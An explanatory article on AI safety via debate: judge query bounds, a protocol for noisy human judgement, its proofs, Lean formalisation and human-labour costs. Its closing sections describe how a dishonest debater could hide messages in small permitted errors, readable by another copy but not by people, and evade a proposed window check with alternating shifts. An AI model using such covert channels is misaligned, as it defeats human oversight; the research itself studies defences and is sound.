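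To prove this, let A argue that f(x) = 1. A writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. B then points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if A has given it the value 0. The judge reads the pointer, which takes log(size) bits, and then three more bits for the values of that gate and its two inputs. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired, so the judge can find the inputs without B's help.

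If f(x) is 1 and A is honest, every gate is correct and the output is 1, so B can't win by pointing to anything. If f(x) is 0, either A has written 0 at the output or at least one gate is wrong, and an honest B points to that output or a wrong gate. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits. In the paper, the debater who argues for 0 writes out the circuit instead, but the number of bits read is the same.

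The paper also describes a debate about a circuit that works back from the output to the inputs. A claims that the output is 1. If the output comes from an AND gate, B picks an input to that gate that it says is 0, and A must defend that input as 1. If the output comes from an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, A picks the input it says is 1. They continue until they reach one of the original input bits, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus the input bit. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels, the judge would read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the pointer.

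Whatever the rules of the debate, a deterministic judge must read more than log n bits if f depends on all n input bits. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place, the second can be in one of two places depending on the first, and the third in one of four. Over all possible debates, a judge who reads at most q bits can therefore look in at most 2^q − 1 different places. These must include all n input bits, because a bit that the judge never reads cannot change the verdict, so 2^q − 1 must be at least n. A randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still has to read at least log n − 3 bits.

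The paper's main theorem is that a judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly by reading O(log n) bits. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. A judge who reads everything and has a hint of the same kind can decide exactly the same problems through polynomial-length debates, so reading only O(log n) bits does not reduce the set of problems the judge can decide.

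One direction of the proof starts from a debate with a polynomial-time judge, as in the 2018 theorem. The judge's procedure can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. After the original debate, A writes out the value of every gate in this circuit, and B points to an error. The judge checks only that gate instead of running the whole procedure. If the circuit has n³ gates, the judge reads at most 3 log n + 3 bits.

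In the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a·log n bits for some constant a. Then there are fewer than nᵃ places it could look. The debaters can leave out any round that contains none of these places, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after every possible series of bits, and this table serves as the hint.

The paper's upper bound on the number of bits read rises with the complexity of the problem. For an input of one million bits, the bound is 23 if the circuit has a million gates and 63 if it has n³, or 10¹⁸. Both are still very little reading. However, the paper concludes that such an input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem, and its bound is close to that only when the circuit has few more gates than the input has bits.

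It is also hard to show that a particular problem needs more than this minimum. If a problem in NP required at least log n + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates by the circuit bound. The best such lower bound the paper cites is about 5n, so a small improvement in the lower bound for debate would be a breakthrough in the study of circuits.

The logarithmic minimum is compatible with an older theorem, which Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits to Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor. They showed that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge reads only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. That count leaves out the input bits the judge reads, whereas debate query complexity includes them. Their judge may also accept a false claim with some probability. The proof uses the PCP theorem, a result about proofs that can be checked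 by reading a few random bits, and the 2023 paper notes that this theorem fails for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement.

The 2026 paper gives its debaters unlimited computing power, but the circuit debate hardly needs it. Each honest debater only has to evaluate the circuit once, which takes polynomial time for a circuit of polynomial size. The theorem about PSPACE/poly does need unlimited power, because the debates it starts from may require exponential computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the amount the judge reads can stay logarithmic when the debaters' computation is bounded.

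Debate query complexity also counts bits rather than human judgements. Suppose the input is a list of 10,000 bits that record whether a lawyer would accept each clause of the contract, and f is 1 if they are all 1. B names a clause with a 14-bit number, and the judge looks up that clause's bit, so the judge reads 15 bits in total. The lower bound means that no rules could reduce this below 14. Only one of the 15 bits requires a lawyer's judgement, but the measure counts all 15 equally. The 2026 paper also leaves open how questions about human values would change the count. The 2023 transcript debate already limits such questions to one per debate for any M that runs in polynomial time, as long as every lawyer would give the same answer.

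## The protocol for noisy human judgement

Lawyers disagree about borderline clauses, so a question about such a clause has no single correct answer for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list noisy human judgement first among the problems with the earlier theory of debate. They model an answer as the judgement of a randomly chosen person, much as developers already do when they train language models on human ratings. This makes the human-judgement oracle a stochastic oracle. If 60% of lawyers would accept a clause, each query about it returns "yes" with probability 0.6, independently of all other queries, including earlier ones about the same clause.

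M's output then varies from run to run. To decide a yes-or-no question, M has to output "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. A therefore claims that M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this.

### Why naming a wrong answer no longer works

Noisy answers let B beat an honest A in the transcript debate, sometimes more than half the time. Suppose M asks 101 lawyers about one clause and outputs the majority answer. If 60% of lawyers would accept the clause, M outputs "yes" about 98% of the time, but an honest transcript contains about 40 rejections. B can point to any one rejection, and the lawyer the judge asks will contradict it 60% of the time.

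A dishonest A can exploit the same uncertainty. If only 40% of lawyers would accept the clause, A can still write down 101 acceptances. A real run would almost never produce this record, but each acceptance is an answer some lawyer could have given. Asking more lawyers does not help the judge, because their answers may show that 40% accept the clause, but any single recorded acceptance is consistent with that rate.

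The protocol for noisy judgement requires A to state a probability for each answer, because the judge can check whether a stated probability is wrong. If A says that 60% of lawyers would accept a clause and the true figure is 40%, the judge can discover the error by asking enough lawyers. Once A has stated the probability, a random draw that A can't control decides which answer goes into the transcript.

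### The rules

The debate builds M's transcript one bit at a time, over T rounds. Let yₜ be the bit that M writes at step t, and aₜ the bit that the debate records. To produce yₜ, M reads certain earlier entries, whose positions form the set I(t). The true probability that the next bit is 1, given what the debate has recorded so far, is

pₜ = Pr[yₜ = 1 | y_I(t) = a_I(t)].

For a question to people, pₜ is the share who would answer "yes". For a mechanical step, such as copying a bit, it is 0 or 1. The rules also use a number d, which is 150K rounded up, where K measures how sensitive M is to errors in the probabilities. Round t goes as follows:

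1. A states a probability p̂ₜ, which should equal pₜ.
2. A separate copy of A and a separate copy of B each supply a number between 0 and 1. Neither sees the other's number, and an honest debater's copy picks its number uniformly at random.
3. The two numbers are added modulo 1, which means dropping the whole part of the sum. Call the result zₜ.
4. A records aₜ = 1 if zₜ ≤ p̂ₜ, and aₜ = 0 otherwise.
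5. B may stop the debate, and should do so if A has not followed the rules. Otherwise the next round begins.

If B stops the debate in round t, the judge draws 192d² ln 100 samples of step t. If the step is a question to people, each sample is one person's answer. If it is mechanical, the judge carries it out. A loses if the share of ones in the sample differs from p̂ₜ by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins. If B never stops the debate, the judge's verdict is the last recorded bit, a_T.

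Suppose A states that a lawyer would accept a clause with probability 0.40, and the two copies supply 0.62 and 0.75. The sum is 1.37, so zₜ is 0.37. Because this is below 0.40, A records an acceptance. B can challenge only the figure of 0.40, not the acceptance.

### Why one honest debater makes the draw fair

The sum, with its whole part dropped, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whenever at least one copy picks its number uniformly and independently of the other. Suppose A is honest, B is dishonest, and B's copy always supplies 0.75. The full sum is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.75 and 1.75. Dropping the whole part moves values between 1 and 1.75 down to between 0 and 0.75 and leaves values between 0.75 and 1 unchanged, so the result is uniform between 0 and 1.

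The same happens for any other number B's copy could supply, so B cannot influence the draw, even with unlimited computing power. The argument also works with the roles reversed. In both cases, the debate records a 1 with probability exactly p̂ₜ.

The copies must not see each other's numbers. If B's copy knew that A's copy had picked 0.62, it could supply 0.37, bring the sum to 0.99, and force the debate to record a rejection. A must also state its probability before seeing the result of the draw. Otherwise, it could adjust the probability just enough to get the answer it wanted.

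The printed rules let A cheat by stating an accurate probability and then recording the wrong bit. If B stopped the debate, A would still win, because the judge checks only the probability. Adding the numbers and recording the bit require no judgement, so ordinary software should do both.

### How small errors add up

Any estimate from a finite sample is slightly off, so B and the judge have to tolerate small errors. A dishonest A can exploit this in every round. Suppose every lawyer would accept every clause of the 10,000-clause contract, but A claims that one is unacceptable. M asks one lawyer about each clause and outputs "yes" if any lawyer rejects a clause, so the true probability of a "yes" is zero.

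A states that each clause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rejection. Each of these figures is close to the truth, but over 10,000 draws, the probability of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, T errors of size 1/T can change the probability of the verdict by an amount that does not shrink as T grows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on M. For K > 0, M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

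sup_x |Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|.

M^O means M with O answering its questions, and "sup" can be read as "the largest value of". The right side contains the largest difference between the two oracles' answer probabilities for any question z. The left side is the largest resulting change in M's probability of outputting "yes" on any input x. If K is 2 and no answer probability changes by more than 0.01, M's probability of outputting "yes" changes by less than 0.02.

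Every machine that runs for T steps meets the condition for some K proportional to T, because an error of ε at each step can change the outcome by at most Tε. The machine that looks for a single rejection needs a K of about 10,000. The protocol saves human labour only for machines with a much smaller K.

In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable demand. Any measurement of how people answer a question will contain small errors, and if these can reverse M's verdict, there is little point in computing it accurately. They compare two statistics about a population's yes-or-no answers. A few wrong answers hardly change the average, but a single one changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

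### The theorem

Suppose a K-Lipschitz machine M decides L in time T and asks questions of l bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is then an

(O(K²T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²))-debate protocol

with cross-examination that decides L with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The honest side therefore wins at least 60% of the time.

Compared with the transcript debate, the honest debaters' time rises by a factor of K², and the number of questions put to people rises from at most one to O(K²). This number does not depend on T, so a longer run requires no more human labour if K stays constant. The saving disappears once K² is as large as T, because M asks people at most T questions.

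These bounds come from sampling. An honest debater estimates the probability at each of the T steps from 192d² ln(100T) samples, using its own predictions of human answers. The debaters need the extra factor of log T because their estimates have to be good at every step, whereas the judge samples only one step, and only if B stops the debate. The l log T in the judge's running time comes from reading the relevant entries, as in the transcript debate.

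### Why an honest A wins a true claim

The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true probability. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the average of N samples is off by s or more with probability below 2e^(−s²N/3).

In each round, an honest A draws its samples and states their average as its estimate of the probability. By the Chernoff bound, this estimate is off by more than 1/(8d) with probability below 1/(50T). The chance of an error that large in at least one of the T rounds is therefore below 1/50.

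Suppose for now that B never stops the debate. The debate is then a run of M with a substitute oracle, whose answers follow the probabilities A stated instead of the true ones. A's probabilities are within 1/d of the true ones, so the Lipschitz condition limits the change in M's probability of outputting "yes" to less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

The proof builds the substitute oracle backwards from the end of the debate. Once all T bits are on record, the judge outputs the last one, so there is nothing to replace. One round earlier, A still has to state a probability for the last bit. The proof changes the oracle so that its answer to that question follows A's stated probability. It then does the same for the round before, keeping the changes already made for later rounds. When it reaches the start, the substitute oracle describes the whole debate.

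The proof works backwards to account for a B that chooses when to stop. At each point, we already have a lower bound on A's chance of winning if the debate continues, and can compare it with A's chance if B stops.

If B stops the debate, the judge's estimate is within 1/(8d) of the truth with probability above 49/50. When it is, A wins, because A's figure is also within 1/(8d) of the truth and the two differ by less than 1/(4d). A dishonest B therefore has less than a 1 in 50 chance of winning by stopping. B may still do better by stopping if the run has reached a point where M is certain to output "yes", because B would then be certain to lose by continuing.

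To allow for this, the proof compares the debate with a machine M′ that runs exactly like M but, at the end, changes a "yes" to a "no" with probability 1/50. At every point in the run, M′ therefore has at most a 49/50 chance of ending in "yes". A wins a stopped debate with a higher probability than that, so stopping never reduces A's chance of winning below M′'s chance of ending in "yes".

M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3 when the claim is true. Allowing for the errors in A's figures, for B's option to stop, and for the chance that one of A's estimates is badly off gives

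Pr[A wins] ≥ (2/3 − 1/150) × 49/50 × 49/50 ≈ 0.634,

which is above 3/5.

### Why an honest B defeats a false claim

An honest B draws as many samples in each round as an honest A would. It stops the debate if its estimate differs from A's figure by 1/(2d) or more. A can now state any probability, so the proof covers misstatements of different sizes.

| Error in A's figure | What B does | What follows |
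|---|---|---|
| Small: below 3/(8d) | Continues, except with probability below 1/(50T) | The run goes on with a small error |
| Medium: from 3/(8d) to 3/(4d) | May stop or continue | If B stops, the judge rejects the claim with probability above 49/50. Otherwise the run goes on with an error below 1/d |
| Large: 3/(4d) or more | Stops, except with probability below 1/(50T) | If B stops, the judge rejects the claim with probability above 49/50 |

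B's threshold is twice the judge's, which protects B from its own sampling errors. If B used the judge's threshold of 1/(4d), it would sometimes stop the debate over an error that the judge's sample didn't confirm, and lose. The higher threshold lets some medium-sized errors pass, but the Lipschitz condition ensures that they do little harm.

After a large misstatement, A has less than a 1/25 chance of winning, because it wins only if B misses the misstatement or the judge's sample is misleading. A might still try one late in a run that is likely to end in "no". The proof handles this with another altered machine, which changes a final "no" to a "yes" with probability 1/25. At every point in the run, this machine has at least a 1/25 chance of ending in "yes", so a large misstatement never gives A a better chance than the machine has.

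M outputs "yes" with probability below 1/3 when the claim is false. The proof adds 1/150 for errors that B lets pass, up to 1/25 for the altered machine, and 1/50 for the chance that B stops over a small error:

Pr[A wins] ≤ 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

### Two gaps in the printed condition

The backward construction needs a stronger condition than the printed definition of K-Lipschitz. The definition covers only oracles that answer a given question with the same probability every time, but A can state a different probability each time the question comes up, depending on the answers so far.

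Suppose that people are evenly divided on a question, and that M asks it twice and outputs "yes" if the two answers differ, which happens half the time. If the probability of a "yes" were 0.51 both times, the answers would differ only slightly less often, 49.98% of the time. But A can state that the probability of a "yes" the second time is 0.49 if the first answer was "yes" and 0.51 if it was "no", and then the answers differ 51% of the time.

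Holland and colleagues spell out the stronger condition when they reanalyse the protocol. Under this condition, replacing the probability at every step with another within 1/d of it changes M's probability of outputting "yes" by at most K/d, even if each replacement depends on everything recorded so far.

The printed definition also doesn't cover mechanical steps, because it limits only the effect of errors in the oracle's answers. A machine that makes no oracle queries, writes a 0 and copies it 1,000 times satisfies the definition with K = 1, so d is 150 and the honest B lets errors below 1/300 pass. At each copying step, A can state that the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.003, when the true probability is zero. The chance that a 1 appears within 1,000 draws is about 95%, and once it does, A can copy it honestly to the end.

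Under the stronger condition, this machine would have a K of about 1,000, and the protocol would take a lot of work. A solution that takes less work is to require exact probabilities of 0 or 1 at mechanical steps. B and the judge can carry out such a step themselves, so they don't need to ask anyone or allow for sampling error.

### Small errors that all point the same way

Even where the theorem holds, A can use small misstatements to pass on unrelated information with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Holland and colleagues quantify this for an A that shifts its estimates by a fixed amount below 1/(16d), always in the direction that signals a hidden fact. Against an honest B, this A's chance of winning is within about 1.3 percentage points of M's probability of outputting "yes".

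They propose letting B challenge A's average error over the last W rounds as well as its error in a single round. Random sampling errors partly cancel in an average but a constant shift does not, so the judge can apply a stricter threshold of 1/(4d√W). For W = 100, this is a tenth of the usual threshold. They prove that an A with a constant shift of at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest A with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5.

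The drawback is that the judge must sample all W rounds when B makes such a challenge. If every round is a question to people, a window of 100 rounds requires more than 100 times as many human answers as an ordinary challenge.

### A dispute about a study of caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of existing studies:

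1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results using a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to look for sources of variation between the studies.

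This plan is the machine M, and the scientific literature is its input. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so M queries the human-judgement oracle about it. The statistical calculations are mechanical. A carries out the plan and lists everything relevant to each decision, such as the passages that explain why a study is included or left out, and B checks each step.

Suppose A reaches a study that it considers flawed and states that a person would agree with probability 3/4. If the copies' numbers again give 0.37, the debate records the study as flawed and the analysis leaves it out. If they give 0.90, the debate records no flaw, and A has to include the study even though it expects most people to object. Different runs of the debate can therefore combine different sets of studies. A claims that at least two-thirds of such runs would find that caffeine improves learning.

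Suppose the debate leaves the study out, and B expects only 40% of people to call it flawed. B stops the debate, and the judge sends the study to human raters. B wins if about 40% of them call it flawed, and A wins if the share is close enough to 3/4.

The judge tests only A's prediction of what people would say. If B thinks the study is sound but agrees that three-quarters of people would call it flawed, B has no reason to stop the debate. A can also lose by predicting too low a figure. If 90% of raters call the study flawed, A's prediction of three-quarters is wrong and B wins.

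Even with K = 1, the raters' share has to be within 1/600 of 3/4, or about 0.17 percentage points, to count as close enough. Measuring it that precisely takes a very large sample.

### The computer-checked version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They did so mainly to learn the language. Irving, who announced the code, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023) and hoped the basic definitions would be useful for later results.

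In the code for the protocol, Alice, Bob and Vera correspond to A, B and the judge. In each round, Alice sees the bits so far and states a probability. If Bob accepts it, the program draws the next bit with that probability and the debate continues. If Bob rejects it, Vera gives the verdict and the debate ends.

This version generates random bits differently from the printed protocol. The program draws each bit itself, so there are no numbers from separate copies to add, and A cannot record the wrong bit. The code represents only probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, so it can represent a random bit but not a uniform number between 0 and 1. This restriction avoids some technical conditions about integrals in the proof.

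In the code, Bob also has to accept or reject Alice's probability before the program draws the bit, whereas the printed rules let B see the bit first. A dishonest B might then stop only after an unfavourable draw. The printed proof covers this case by treating the two values of the bit separately.

The constants differ too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the ones in the code. The code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains that the printed Lipschitz condition has to hold for all inputs at once, while the formal one applies to a single input. This makes the formal theorem slightly stronger, because M may be very sensitive on some inputs without affecting the guarantee for others.

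The formal statement gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5, which puzzled the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Irving explained that both numbers are probabilities of success and only need to exceed one half. In the code, soundness is the chance that an honest Bob defeats a false claim, so 3/5 corresponds to the paper's limit of 2/5 on the chance that the judge accepts a false claim.

The formalisation covers correctness and the number of oracle queries each player makes. To count queries, it represents each player as a computation that can query an oracle but has no access to its inner workings. It counts only those queries as time, so the other operations in the printed time bounds rest on the written proof. It does not cover memory use. Lean also checks only the definitions in the code, not the printed rules for mechanical steps, which still need the stricter check.

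## What the noisy-judgement guarantee costs in numbers

The O(K²) limit on the judge's questions to people leaves out a constant multiplier, which is about 20 million in the printed rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that earlier work had established what debate can solve in principle but had not analysed how much human oversight it needs in practice. But the 2023 rules state every constant, so the number of questions is easy to work out.

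### The price of one dispute

Suppose K is 1, so that d is 150. When B stops the debate, the judge collects

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to a single question. If each answer took a lawyer five minutes at $500 an hour, one dispute about one clause would cost about $830 million.

The number is so large because the debate depends on very small differences in probability. An honest A must state each probability to within 1/(8d), which is 1/1200 or 0.08 percentage points. The judge rejects A's figure if it is off by 1/600 or more, and B stops the debate at a gap of 1/300. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so measuring an opinion ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many answers.

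The step of the printed proof that justifies this sample size has 48d² in one exponent where it should have 192d², but the error probability of 1/50 is correct.

The debaters need even larger samples. If M asks people a million questions, an honest debater makes 192d² ln(100T), or 79.6 million, predictions of human answers for each question. The total of about 80 trillion predictions would take 2,500 years on one processor at a millisecond each. Under the theorem, debaters get only individual yes-or-no answers, though a language model might state a probability directly instead of estimating it from samples.

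The number of samples the debaters need per step grows slowly with the length of the run. If the run is a thousand times longer, they need 37% more samples per step.

### When the judge starts to save

Without a debate, the company could run M directly and pay people to answer every question. At K = 1, a debate that ends in a dispute saves human answers only if M asks more than 19.9 million questions. For a procedure that asks about 10,000 clauses, the dispute would take about 2,000 times as many answers as having a lawyer answer for every clause.

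The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate, so the company has to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. To reach 99%, it needs at least 133 debates. If B stops every one, the judge needs 2.65 billion answers.

A single direct run of M is guaranteed to be right only two-thirds of the time, so reaching 99% reliability takes 47 runs. At equal reliability, the debate needs fewer human answers than running M directly once M asks more than about 56 million questions.

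### How far better constants would help

The theorem is about growth rates, and its constants could be improved a lot. Irving described the paper as "just a baby step". The Lean version reaches the same 3/5 with different constants, so the figure of 20 million comes from the printed rules, not from the theorem itself.

Two changes to the printed proof reduce the number of samples it needs. The first replaces the Chernoff bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of an error of s or more to 2e^(−2s²N). This change alone cuts the number of samples to a sixth. Holland and colleagues use this inequality in part of their analysis but keep the original sample sizes.

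The second change is to spread the permitted error differently. M is right with probability 2/3 and the debate only has to reach 3/5, so the proof can afford to lose 1/15. The printed version uses just 1/150 of this for small errors in A's figures, which is what forces d up to 150K. Suppose instead that d is 20K and that each allowance of 1/50 for bad samples becomes 1/200. The two bounds are then

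Pr[A wins a true claim] ≥ (2/3 − 1/20) × (199/200)² ≈ 0.611

Pr[A wins a false claim] ≤ 1/3 + 1/20 + 3/200 ≈ 0.398,

which still meet the theorem's 3/5 and 2/5.

| For K = 1 | Printed constants | Tighter constants |
|---|---|---|
| d | 150 | 20 |
| Accuracy required of an honest A | 1/1200 | 1/160 |
| Gap at which B stops the debate | 1/300 | 1/40 |
| Human answers per dispute | 19.9 million | 77,000 |
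| Debater's predictions per step, for T = 1 million | 79.6 million | 254,000 |
| Human answers for 99% reliability | 2.65 billion | 10.2 million |
| Questions M must ask before 99% reliability is cheaper by debate | 56 million | 217,000 |

Tighter constants cut the judge's work by a factor of about 260. One dispute would still take 77,000 answers, or about $3.2 million at the lawyers' rates, so the 10,000-clause contract remains cheaper to check by hand. The guarantee becomes worthwhile only for procedures that would otherwise ask people hundreds of thousands of questions, and only if K is small.

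### How K depends on the task

K measures how sharply M's verdict responds to a small change in opinion. If M asks one person one question and repeats the answer, its chance of saying "yes" changes exactly as much as opinion does, so K is 1. A debate about this M would be pointless, because checking its one-person procedure would require the judge to ask 20 million people.

K can't be much lower than this. To reverse M's verdict, a change in opinion has to move the probability that M outputs "yes" from above 2/3 to below 1/3, a drop of more than 1/3. Opinion can change by at most 1, so K must be more than 1/3 if opinion can reverse the verdict at all. Under the printed rules, a dispute therefore takes at least 2.3 million answers.

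Suppose M asks a million people the same question and reports the majority answer. If 70% of people would say "yes", M will almost certainly report "yes", and this remains true until the share falls close to one half. Opinion has to move by about 20 percentage points to reverse the answer, so K is about 1/0.2, or 5. K stays below 5 even if M asks a billion people.

The saving disappears when people are almost evenly divided. At an exact split, moving everyone's chance of saying "yes" by a small amount changes the chance of a majority "yes" by about 0.8√T times that amount. The theorem doesn't cover an exact split, because M is then equally likely to give either verdict. But if 50.02% of a million voters would say "yes", M says "yes" two-thirds of the time, and K is still about 780. K² is then about 0.6T, so the number of questions the judge asks, O(K²), grows as fast as the number M asks.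 Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore claim savings only when K grows more slowly than √T.

No other debate rules could avoid this. Suppose the true share is either 50.02% or 49.98%, so that M gives opposite verdicts in the two cases. In each case, the dishonest debater can act exactly as it would if it were the honest debater in the other case. The debaters then say the same things in both cases, and the judge can tell the cases apart only by asking people. For the honest side to win 60% of the time, the judge needs at least about 200,000 answers, a fifth of what M would collect.

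A chain in which every answer must be "yes" is even worse. For the contract procedure that asks one lawyer about each of 10,000 clauses, K is about 10,000, so one dispute would take 2,000 trillion answers under the printed rules. This M is a poor procedure even without a debate, because it accepts a good contract two-thirds of the time only if fewer than about 1 in 25,000 lawyers would reject the average clause.

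### Designing a task with a small K

Even when K is low, a debate may not be worthwhile, because random sampling can be enough. When 70% of people agree, the judge can find the majority by asking a few dozen of them. If M instead takes a majority over many different questions, the judge can sample the questions. Debate is more useful when a single bad clause among thousands decides the verdict, because random checks would probably miss it. But in that kind of task, a simple chain of answers has a very large K.

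The designer can avoid this by building repetition into M. Suppose that, for each clause, at least 80% of lawyers give the same answer. M could ask 101 lawyers about each clause and accept the contract if the majority says "yes" every time. Opinion about the good clauses would then have to move by about 14 percentage points before a wrong majority somewhere in the contract became almost certain, and K would fall from about 10,000 to about 7.

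| Procedure M | Questions M asks | K | Answers per dispute, printed constants | Answers per dispute, tighter constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 1 | 1 | 19.9 million | 77,000 |
| Majority of a million people, 70% saying "yes" | 1 million | 5 | 497 million | 1.9 million |
| Majority of a million people, 50.02% saying "yes" | 1 million | 780 | 12 trillion | 47 billion |
| 10,000 clauses, one lawyer each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 trillion | 7.7 trillion |
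| 10,000 clauses, 101 lawyers each | 1.01 million | 7.1 | 1 billion | 3.9 million |
| 100,000 clauses, 101 lawyers each | 10.1 million | 8.8 | 1.5 billion | 5.9 million |

A dispute takes fewer answers than running M once only in the last row, and only with the tighter constants. The extra 100 lawyers per clause cost the company very little, because the debaters predict their answers and the judge asks real lawyers only about the disputed answer. As contracts get longer, M needs only slightly more lawyers per clause to keep K from rising, so the saving grows.

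This design depends on at least 80% of lawyers agreeing. A clause that divides them almost evenly would bring back the close-vote problem. The designer therefore has to word the questions so that most people give the same answer, or give M a rule for setting doubtful clauses aside. Such a rule needs care, because a sharp cut-off at 80% agreement would be just as sensitive for a clause with 80% agreement.

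The designer must also know K before the debate starts, because the rules use it to set d. We can calculate K for the vote and the contract, but we have no formula for a plan in ordinary language, such as the study of caffeine. Suppose that, under the plan, caffeine is judged to work whenever a statistical test passes a fixed threshold. If the evidence lies near that threshold, including or excluding one study could reverse the conclusion. A designer who assumes too small a K will make d too small, and the errors that B lets pass may then change the verdict.

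The choice of whose judgement counts can also reduce the number of judgements needed. If the designer replaces randomly chosen lawyers with a fixed panel of 500 whose answers do not change, the judge can ask all 500 and learn the exact share, whatever K is. But the debaters have to predict the opinions of those particular lawyers. With the printed constants and K = 1, A's prediction would have to be off by less than one panel member's answer.

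### Messages hidden in permitted errors

The constants also determine how much A can communicate through the small errors that B lets pass. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which A also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. They represent the hidden matter as Q, which is +1 or −1, and A adds ΔQ to each honest estimate. If Δ is below 1/(16d), which is 1/2400 for K = 1, the shift hardly affects A's chance of winning.

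The message builds up slowly in the recorded answers. Holland and colleagues measure it as mutual information, the number of bits by which the record reduces a reader's uncertainty about Q. They prove that this is at least proportional to

h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the uncertainty about Q at the start. The amount therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds until it reaches a fixed share of h. Their discussion prints ΔT in one place, but the proof supports Δ²T, so a shift half as large needs four times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that every true probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, because there is little room to shift an answer that is nearly certain.

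Suppose people are evenly divided on every question and A shifts its figures by 1/2400. Over a million rounds, this adds or removes about 417 "yes" answers, while chance alone typically changes the total by about 500. A reader who knows the true probabilities could then guess Q correctly about 80% of the time, and more than 99% of the time after ten million rounds.

The reader needs to know those probabilities very precisely. A human judge would not know them that precisely, and if B lets the debate finish, the judge in the 2023 protocol needs to read only the last bit. Holland and colleagues point out that the concern is greater when a developer keeps the full record for auditing or for use in other systems. Another copy of A could calculate the probabilities and read a message that people can't see.

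If B stops the debate, a single figure can reveal Q. An honest estimate from R samples is always a multiple of 1/R, such as 3/10 for ten samples. Adding Δ and subtracting Δ generally produce two sets of possible figures with no value in common, so anyone who knows R and Δ can tell whether A added or subtracted. Rounding A's figures would remove this signal. Holland and colleagues mention changing the precision of A's reports as a possible remedy, but leave its effects to a separate analysis.

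Some information can leak even when A states every probability correctly. In another example, M searches a list for any marked entry by looking at random positions. One half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other, so the entry M finds lies in the fuller half three-quarters of the time. A correct answer to the search therefore also gives evidence about where the other marked entries are.

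### The cost of catching a constant shift

The remedy that Holland and colleagues do analyse lets B challenge A's average error over the last W rounds. For each of those rounds, the judge draws 192d² ln(100W) samples. With K = 1 and a window of 100 rounds, this comes to 39.8 million answers per round and 4 billion in total, which is 200 times as many as an ordinary dispute requires.

A window of 100 rounds is also too short to rule out these messages. The guarantee applies only to shifts of at least 1/(d√W), which is 1/1500 here, whereas A can safely use any shift below 1/2400. W must reach 256 for the guarantee's threshold to fall to 1/2400, and a challenge then takes 11.2 billion answers. By staying just below the limit, A can still reveal an amount of information proportional to T/W. Doubling the window therefore halves what A can reveal but slightly more than doubles the number of human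 answers.

A could also avoid the check altogether by changing the direction of its shift in a pattern. If it adds ΔQ in even rounds and subtracts it in odd ones, the shifts cancel over any window with an even number of rounds. A reader who knows the pattern still learns as much about Q as before. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits the particular strategy they study and does not make the record confidential.

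## Proposed solutions and the arguments that must be written out

In the protocols described so far, the contract or research plan already exists, and the debaters argue about whether it passes M's checks. But a company that wants an AI system to draft a contract starts with only a brief describing what it wants to buy and on what terms. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a version of debate in which A proposes the solution and then defends it.

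In the paper, a witness w is a proposed solution together with its supporting argument. The input x is now the brief. M checks whether w is a good answer to x, querying people where it needs their judgement. A claims that some w passes this check and must produce one.

### Solutions that people help to check

A completed Sudoku grid is a witness for a question in NP, because a computer can check the grid alone. To check a contract, M has to ask lawyers. Questions of this kind belong to NP^O, the version of NP in which M can query the human-judgement oracle O. A set L of inputs is in NP^O if there is a polynomial-time machine M such that

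x ∈ L if and only if M^O(x, w) = 1 for some w of length polynomial in n.

If human answers are noisy, the matching class is MA^O. Here M may also make random choices, and there is a polynomial p(n) for which

- if x ∈ L, then Pr[M^O(x, w) = 1] > 2/3 for some w of length p(n);
- if x ∉ L, then Pr[M^O(x, w) = 1] < 1/3 for every w of length p(n).

The second condition has to cover every w because a dishonest A can pick whichever one has the best chance of slipping through.

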